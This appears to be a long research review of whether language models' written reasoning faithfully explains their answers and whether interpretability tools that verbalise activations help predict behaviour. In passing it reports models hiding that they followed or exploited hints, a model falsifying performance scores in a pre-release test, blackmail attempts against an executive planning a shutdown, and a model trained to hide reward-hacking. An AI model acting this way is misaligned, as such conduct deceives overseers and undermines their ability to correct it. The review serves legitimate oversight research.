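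In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to do so, but their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

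Newer results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Among answers affected by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied by kind of hint, from 53.9 percent for an expert's opinion to 35.5 percent for a hint that the model had given a certain answer earlier.

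Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model has nothing to comment on when a hint agrees with its own working.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) tested another two open models, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested three small, non-reasoning ones.

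| Experimenters | Model | Affected answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |
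| Zaman and Srivastava | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B | 20% or less |

A reasoning model's answer usually includes a short explanation, separate from its reasoning, which may be all a user reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had given the hinted answer and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning 93 percent of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

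Those figures are rough. The word list included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in almost any reasoning, and a model can mention a professor without attributing the answer to him. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, so some of these may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. But accidental word matches should occur in both the reasoning and the answer, though less often in a short answer, and they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. An explanation given to the user can therefore leave out a cause that the model had written down in its reasoning.

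### Necessary, sufficient and complete reasoning

If written reasoning did what it appears to do, the prompt would shape the reasoning and the reasoning would determine the answer:

*prompt → reasoning → answer*

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats Turpin's experiment as a test of whether the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The answers changed with the prompt, but the reasoning gave no sign of the difference, so the prompt must also affect the answer directly. This is possible because a language model can attend to the prompt as easily as to the reasoning when it writes its answer.

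Jia and colleagues use this picture to define three properties that faithful reasoning should have. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the reasoning (the chain of thought) and *A* for the answer.

Reasoning is sufficient if a reader can work out the answer from it alone. *H(A | C)* measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning. It is 2 bits if the reasoning leaves four equally likely answers, 1 bit if it leaves two, and zero if it leaves only one.

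Reasoning is complete if the prompt tells that reader nothing more about the answer:

*I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0*

Suppose the reasoning only narrows the answer to B or C, which leaves a reader with 1 bit of uncertainty about the model's choice. Someone who also sees the professor's hint in the prompt knows the model will choose C, so no uncertainty remains. The hint therefore contributed 1 bit of information to the answer that did not pass through the reasoning.

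Reasoning is necessary if changing it would change the answer. Nobody can establish this by reading the reasoning, because a model may settle on answer C immediately and then write an excellent argument for it. That argument would be sufficient and complete, but it wouldn't have produced the answer.

Even reasoning with all three properties can mislead. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't calculate that cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The traced features showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to the 0.8 it needed. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning arrived at that one instead.

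Someone who read only this reasoning could predict the answer, and changing the 0.8 might well have changed it. The hint influenced the answer through the reasoning, but its influence was presented as a calculation. This reasoning is not "complete" in the stricter sense used by Barez and colleagues, which requires it to disclose every critical cause. An auditor who wants to know why the model wrote 4 needs reasoning that meets this stricter standard.

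### When the written steps carry the computation

Researchers have to interfere with a model's reasoning to find out whether its answer depends on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half was probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after settling on the answer. The amount of post-hoc reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Lanham and colleagues note that such reasoning can still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer and then correctly describe how it did so.

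In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. For example, they changed a 2 to a 7 in a calculation, or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model could then ignore the bad step, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024.

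| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Corrupted steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Factual and academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school maths problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer regardless of what its written reasoning contained. The harder the questions were for the model, the more the written steps affected its answers.

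Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems and sentences in the others, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the type of problem from that of the kind of corruption. They then tested the missing combinations. Misleading sentences in school maths problems led to a wrong answer only 6.5 percent of the time, while changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard led to one 64.5 percent of the time. Difficulty seems to matter far more than the kind of corruption.

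Some of the effect may be suggestibility. Within MMLU, the wrong-answer rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for "global facts", which mostly tests recall. When a model doesn't reliably recall a fact, the words "the answer is clearly B" in its own text may be enough to change its answer, much as they might sway an unsure person. A wrong answer produced this way doesn't show that the model normally computes its answers through its written steps. The arithmetic results are more convincing evidence that it does, because a changed number doesn't give the model a wrong answer to copy. The model has to calculate with that number to end up wrong.

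The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was weaker in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which followed corrupted steps less often in general. This test probably understates how much reasoning models use what they write, because they learn to check their work, and a model that catches a planted error may depend on its reasoning as much as one that misses it.

Written reasoning should matter more on hard tasks, because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it picks a token. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A reader can then see at least the results the answer depended on. Several researchers, including a team at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have argued on such grounds that reasoning tends to be faithful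 when a model needs it to perform well. The argument doesn't help much with the decisions people most want explained, such as turning down a rental application, because a model can easily make them without writing out any reasoning.

### Contradictions without planted hints

Ordinary prompts rarely contain a professor's tip, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. In separate conversations, they asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

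A single contradiction could be a simple mistake or chance. But if a model tends to answer yes to a whole family of questions, that tendency is one of the causes of its answers, and its arguments never mention it. Such cases were fairly rare, but Arcuschin and colleagues think they still matter because people now run models thousands of times on the same problem or let them work for hours, so even rare failures will occur.

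Researchers also found that models sometimes corrected errors silently. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from outside those steps. On problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition, models sometimes made an illogical leap and still reached the right solution. Readers can catch these failures without access to the model if they know enough mathematics to see the gap.

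### Steps that look important

People who read a model's reasoning usually pick out the steps that seem to decide the matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, checked whether the steps that look decisive are the ones that are. They stopped a model after each step of a maths solution and let it finish 50 times from there. The share of runs that ended in its original answer showed how likely that answer was at that point. A step's importance is the change it makes:

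*importance = chance of the final answer after the step − chance before it*

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The remarks look similar, but the first did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52 to about 94 percent.

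Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model to do this helped a lot when the solution was wrong but only a little when it was right. The experiment tested only language models as readers, so it doesn't show how well a mathematician would do.

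As in Jia and Mu's experiment, the results depended on how difficult the problems were. Solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the odds of a correct answer, while solutions to easy problems often contained none. When Du and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 1.7B, the share of responses that were likely, from the first step onwards, to end correctly rose from 24 to 61 percent. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began.

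A high chance of success from the first step doesn't show that the model could do without its written reasoning. The 50 runs from that step include all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so the high chance may only mean that it reasons reliably. Someone who always multiplies 36 by 24 correctly on paper has a high chance of success from the start, and no single line raises it much, but she still needs the paper. The measure identifies the steps at which an uncertain outcome was decided, but it can miss steps that the answer needed and that the model was always going to get right.

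### Why the measured rates differ

Even if everyone used the planted-hint test, their figures would differ, because researchers usually use a program to decide whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint, and these programs disagree. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three of them to identical data and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. They disagreed most about hints that gave an expert's opinion. In 883 of these cases, one program classified the reasoning as faithful and Claude Sonnet classified it as unfaithful, while the reverse happened only twice. The disagreement may depend on whether "the professor says C, but let me check" counts as admitting an influence or only as noting a fact.

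The method used to detect whether a model acknowledged a hint can even reverse the ranking of hints. An expert's opinion was among the hints that models acknowledged least when Sonnet judged the reasoning, but the one they acknowledged most when Young searched for keywords. A ten-point gap between two models from different studies is therefore very weak evidence that the models differ.

Other tests measure something different. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful by this second standard, because it had affected the answer. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the cases that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60 percent did. They also used a method that alters a model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then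 checks whether its answer changes when it answers without writing any reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the failed hint-test cases they could test this way passed.

The hint test checks whether the reasoning names a particular cause, while the other two check whether the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, affects the answer. Reasoning can do one without the other, so the tests can disagree. When Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, the Qwen model acknowledged hints far more often, but hiding its reasoning from it changed its answers less. They concluded that hiding the reasoning was an unreliable way to measure whether the answer needed it. Another possibility is that a model can acknowledge a hint in reasoning that its answer doesn't much depend on.

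### The dispute over written reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues first argued against relying on a model's written reasoning in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (July 2025). In the latest version of the paper, they report that 217 of 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning treated it as a real account of how a model reaches its answers and built their methods or safety claims on it. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

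Zaman and Srivastava reply that critics rely too heavily on the hint test and confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A few sentences can't describe all of the billions of operations behind an answer. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to choose what to include, they argue, it should mention the hint when it gets more chances. They had each model write its reasoning many times and counted how often at least one attempt mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor's opinion at least once in nearly 90 percent of cases, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference for any model when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

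The 90 percent figure offers limited reassurance, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A user who reads one explanation from that model has an 87 percent chance of seeing no mention of the professor. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the failures to mention the metadata and visual hints look like real unfaithfulness, because more attempts did not lead the model to mention them.

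They also found that some of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Such reasoning therefore helps produce the answer, but that doesn't make it a good explanation, since a hint also affected the answer through the invented cosine.

In their reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They consider reasoning that hides a bias actively misleading, because it describes a decision process that didn't operate. They call reasoning that leaves out a memorised shortcut "lossy, not false", and say people can use it if they check it by other means. This leaves the two sides not far apart, since Zaman and Srivastava say explicitly that they don't claim all written reasoning is faithful.

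How useful a model's reasoning is depends mostly on what someone wants it for. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR asks whether reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a much lower standard than recording everything that affected an answer. METR suggests treating the reasoning more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning than as an account of its own thinking. A developer who wants to know whether a model is planning to break into a server can learn a lot from the scratchpad, because a complicated plan takes many steps and the model probably has to write some of them down.

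A rejected applicant wants to know what decided her case. If the model's explanation doesn't mention that the sentence about her move from abroad counted against her, it hardly matters to her whether researchers call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful.

### Experiments that could settle it

A better test would check both the reasons a model gives and the ones it omits. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one in which researchers identify the factors that the model's reasoning presents as decisive, then write a new prompt in which those factors differ. The reasoning is faithful if the model follows its stated rule on both prompts. Researchers would also have to change factors that the reasoning didn't mention, because otherwise a model could pass by naming one real cause and omitting another.

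Observers like Nisbett and Wilson's would be useful here too. One group would read a rental application, the model's decision and its reasoning, while another would read only the application and the decision. Both would then predict the model's decisions on altered applications. If the first group did no better, they would have learned nothing from the reasoning that they couldn't have guessed. Researchers should run this test separately on problems the model can solve without writing anything and on problems it can't, since the work on difficulty suggests the results would differ.

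Researchers could test whether a model omits an influence only because it is selecting what to include. After the model has followed the professor's hint without mentioning it, they would ask whether the professor's opinion made a difference, as Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers about the position of the stockings. They would also ask when the hint was present but had no effect, because otherwise a model that always says yes would look candid. If the model said yes mainly when the hint had changed its answer, Zaman and Srivastava would be right that the information was there and the explanation had left it out. If it replied the same way in both cases, more space or more attempts wouldn't help it report the hint's influence.

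## Whether reading a model's internal activity explains it better than asking the model

A company whose model turned down a rental application can ask the model why or look for the reason in its activations. Several tools turn activations into words, and they sometimes reveal things the model doesn't mention. But when researchers tested three of these tools on everyday behaviour, none helped predict what would change that behaviour.

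### Four tools that turn activations into words

A sparse autoencoder breaks a set of activations into parts. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a restricted code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the sparse kind, in which the code has a great many units but training penalises the network for using more than a few at once. Each unit stands for a feature, a direction in the activations. In an invented example, the result for one word of a rental application might be:

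*activations ≈ 2.1 × "rent and leases" + 1.3 × "moving abroad" + 0.6 × "formal letters"*

Training rewards the network only for reproducing the activations, so features aren't guaranteed to mean anything to a person, though many do. After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. The name can fit those texts and still be wrong. If a feature responds to complaints, but nearly all the complaints in the sample are about landlords, the name "landlords" will seem accurate until the feature is tested on other texts.

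An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes training on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The experimenter adds the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and then asks a question in ordinary English. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains in detail how the activations are added. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the experimenters asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

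According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), current oracles make things up, give vague answers, and offer no way to verify that an answer is faithful. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. A researcher would then learn nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the conversation.

A natural-language autoencoder, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, writes a description without needing a question. It uses two adapted copies of the model. The verbaliser turns the activations at one token into a few short fragments of English. The reconstructor receives only the English and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, which researchers measure as follows:

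*share recovered = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)*

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the share recovered is 0.7. For three Claude models, this share was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify the right activations without being true, just as "the house with the haunted attic" can tell a visitor which house you mean even though no attic is haunted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence than the reconstruction score, because they also tested the effect of editing a description. Before a model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that the line would end in "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations.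 The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

The Jacobian lens, the newest of the four tools, produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

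*J = average of ∂(last-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)*

*J* is a grid with one number for each pairing of an activation at this layer with an activation at the last layer. If slightly raising the third activation at this layer typically raises the seventh activation at the last layer by 0.4 times as much, their number is 0.4. Researchers multiply a layer's activations by *J* and apply the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones those activations generally make the model more likely to say.

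The lens takes little compute and doesn't use a second model that could generate an unfounded description. But it can show only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes one method for scoring longer phrases.

### What a model can report and what it can't

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it correctly, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

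Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, and that the swap did not work just because the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6". Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

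The same pattern can serve several purposes. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

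Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns the J-space. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but the model's reports seem to depend on them heavily. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers tried to change its answer by swapping in the pattern for another item, using either the part inside the J-space or the part outside it. The part inside made up only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variation, yet it moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside.

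Information outside the J-space still affects what the model does. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

A question can also bring information into the J-space that wasn't there before. When the model continued a text with lines of a regular width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping one number's pattern for another's didn't affect where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model could therefore report the length correctly, but the pattern behind its report had not determined where it broke the line.

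This limits what the lens can add to asking. It detects things that a model could say, so it should be most useful when the model leaves one of them out. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a file of performance scores in a pre-release test, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The lens should be much less useful when a cause never enters the J-space. If a model's tendency to reject recent arrivals works like its ability to continue in Spanish, both its explanation and the lens could miss it.

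The lens also doesn't show how the model connects the concepts on its list, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A reader can see that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but an explanation of why the model did something has to include how the model connected them.

### Scoring explanations by what they help people predict

Comparing a list of features with a paragraph of English requires a score that works for both. Mayne and colleagues judge a model's self-explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's other answers. This standard, which Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 as "counterfactual simulatability", can apply to an explanation from any source.

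The score compares how accurately observers predict the effects of edits to the input with and without the explanation:

*gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

A gain of zero means that the explanation hasn't helped, however convincing it seemed.

This method needs many behaviours whose causes researchers have tested. Planted hints provide them easily, but they are all of much the same kind. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for such behaviours in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps:

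1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs a model on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses to a prompt. It then writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. It collects 30 new responses each time, and a separate model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
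4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE drops the weaker cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script that contained a function, "randomNum", with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, rounding gives a number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. It typically worked through the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in its summary.

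When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. Other names gave rates in between.

| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| a, b | 3% |

The agent also ruled out other explanations. Gemma made the error about as often when given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. A comment explaining what the parameters actually did reduced the error rate only to 73 percent.

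Another case closely resembles the stocking study. Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

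### Testing the tools on everyday behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three of the tools, leaving out the Jacobian lens. They turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if by 15 points or less, and discarded results in between. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had considered those edits worth trying.

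Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could consult one of the tools up to five times. The researchers tested 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, then repeated the Gemma test with two other models making the predictions. The table shows the AUC for the Gemma claims, which measures how well these probabilities separated true claims from false ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

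| What the predicting model could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more consultations made no improvement, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

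The predicting models did use the tools' output. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder reversed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The descriptions made Opus more likely to reject claims but no better at telling which were true.

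In an earlier run, the descriptions helped Opus judge a claim about Gemma, which had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot even though MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop recommending MiniLM if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't. Opus lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

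In another case, the descriptions were misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming service Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't matter. The descriptions had suggested a plausible cause instead of the real one, as self-explanations can.

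Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the descriptions for explicit statements that the feature changed by an edit had caused the behaviour, and it found them for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. The descriptions usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but a reader had to guess whether one had caused the other. Less explicit clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the conversation.

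The researchers also had Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Without special training, the Qwen models' explanations didn't improve the other models' predictions. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations did help, but they studied decisions about structured tables of data, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the different results. On the behaviours that CHIVE found, neither looking inside the model nor asking it was better than carefully reading the conversation.

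### Why the tools did better on implanted behaviours

Earlier results were more encouraging. All three tools in the CHIVE test had helped in auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether a tool helps an investigator discover it.

In one of these games, the model has learned to keep a word secret, as in Taboo. An investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but don't appear in the conversation. The Jacobian lens gave a similar result with a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens's list included "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but included neither word for a comparison model without that training.

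Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed in these games because fine-tuning adds something that stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. An investigator learns little from finding "max" and "min" in Gemma's activations, because she can already see both words in the script and needs to know whether they caused the error. So the tools may be good at finding a secret but poor at identifying which part of a prompt mattered.

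Some researchers argue that tools for describing a model's internal activity are most useful for suggesting causes to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

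Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed to find such ideas. They described this behaviour and three others to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, models trained before the results came out, and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60 percent of attempts. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator also has to decide which guess to pursue, and a tool might help with that.

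Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the CHIVE test has limits. They didn't let the predicting models change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the models had to predict. This excluded methods like the spider-to-ant swap, which provide much of the best evidence about what goes on inside models. Some results may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unclear how well any tool could have done. And the test covered only behaviour that researchers can explain by editing a prompt, but they most need these tools when no such edit is available.

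### When looking inside is worthwhile

The company with the rental model can run a counterfactual test by editing the prompt, which is easier than interpreting the model's activations. Looking inside is more useful when prompt edits can't settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it treated the situation as a possible test.

Gurnee and colleagues studied such a case, using a scenario from earlier research in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never tried to in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When the researchers removed the patterns for about thirty such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing so many patterns may have affected more than the model's suspicion that the scenario was fake, but the result is better evidence that this suspicion influenced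 its behavior than the list of words alone. It supports using activations to find something to change and test, but it doesn't establish that people can read a model's reasons from them.

A tool that clearly improved predictions in the CHIVE test would support the broader claim. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training existing tools on CHIVE's data. They also say activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need tools that examine the model's weights or circuits. Anthropic's method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 shows how features influence one another, but Šekrst and Geld point out that each such analysis takes a lot of human work.

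Researchers should also test the tools on facts that a model doesn't readily state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The experimenters give Qwen3-8B either an essay or descriptions of the activations that the essay produced, and ask it to identify the writer's native language, using 32 versions of the question. If the model did better with the descriptions, the tool would have recovered information that the model couldn't or wouldn't report from the essay.

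To test whether the tool can also identify causes, researchers could have the model grade the essays, then grade versions rewritten to remove signs of the writer's native language but otherwise kept as similar as possible. A useful tool would indicate that the language had affected the grade for the essays whose grades changed and not for the others, even though the model had recognised the language in both groups.

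## Whether models can be trained to explain themselves truthfully

Training a model to explain itself requires correct explanations, but developers usually don't know what caused the model's behaviour. Researchers get around this by implanting a cause, measuring the model's internals, or editing its input.

Even then, the "correct" explanations can be rough. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tomoki Doi and colleagues had models classify short texts, for instance as positive or negative in mood. They hid one word at a time and treated the word that most affected the probability of the model's answer as the correct explanation. In "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". But hiding the chosen word reversed the smaller model's classification in only 34 percent of cases, perhaps because several words often supported the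 same classification.

The model's own choices had been much worse, reversing the classification 12 percent of the time. After training on the constructed explanations, its choices reversed the classification of new texts 30 percent of the time. Training on correct classifications instead made almost no difference. Training on imperfect explanations can therefore improve a model's own explanations, at least for these models based on Llama 2, from 2023.

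### Implanted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models random preferences and tested whether they could report them. They invented 100 decision-makers with names such as Macbeth and Thor, each of whom always made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The decision-maker preferred the option with the higher total:

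*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*

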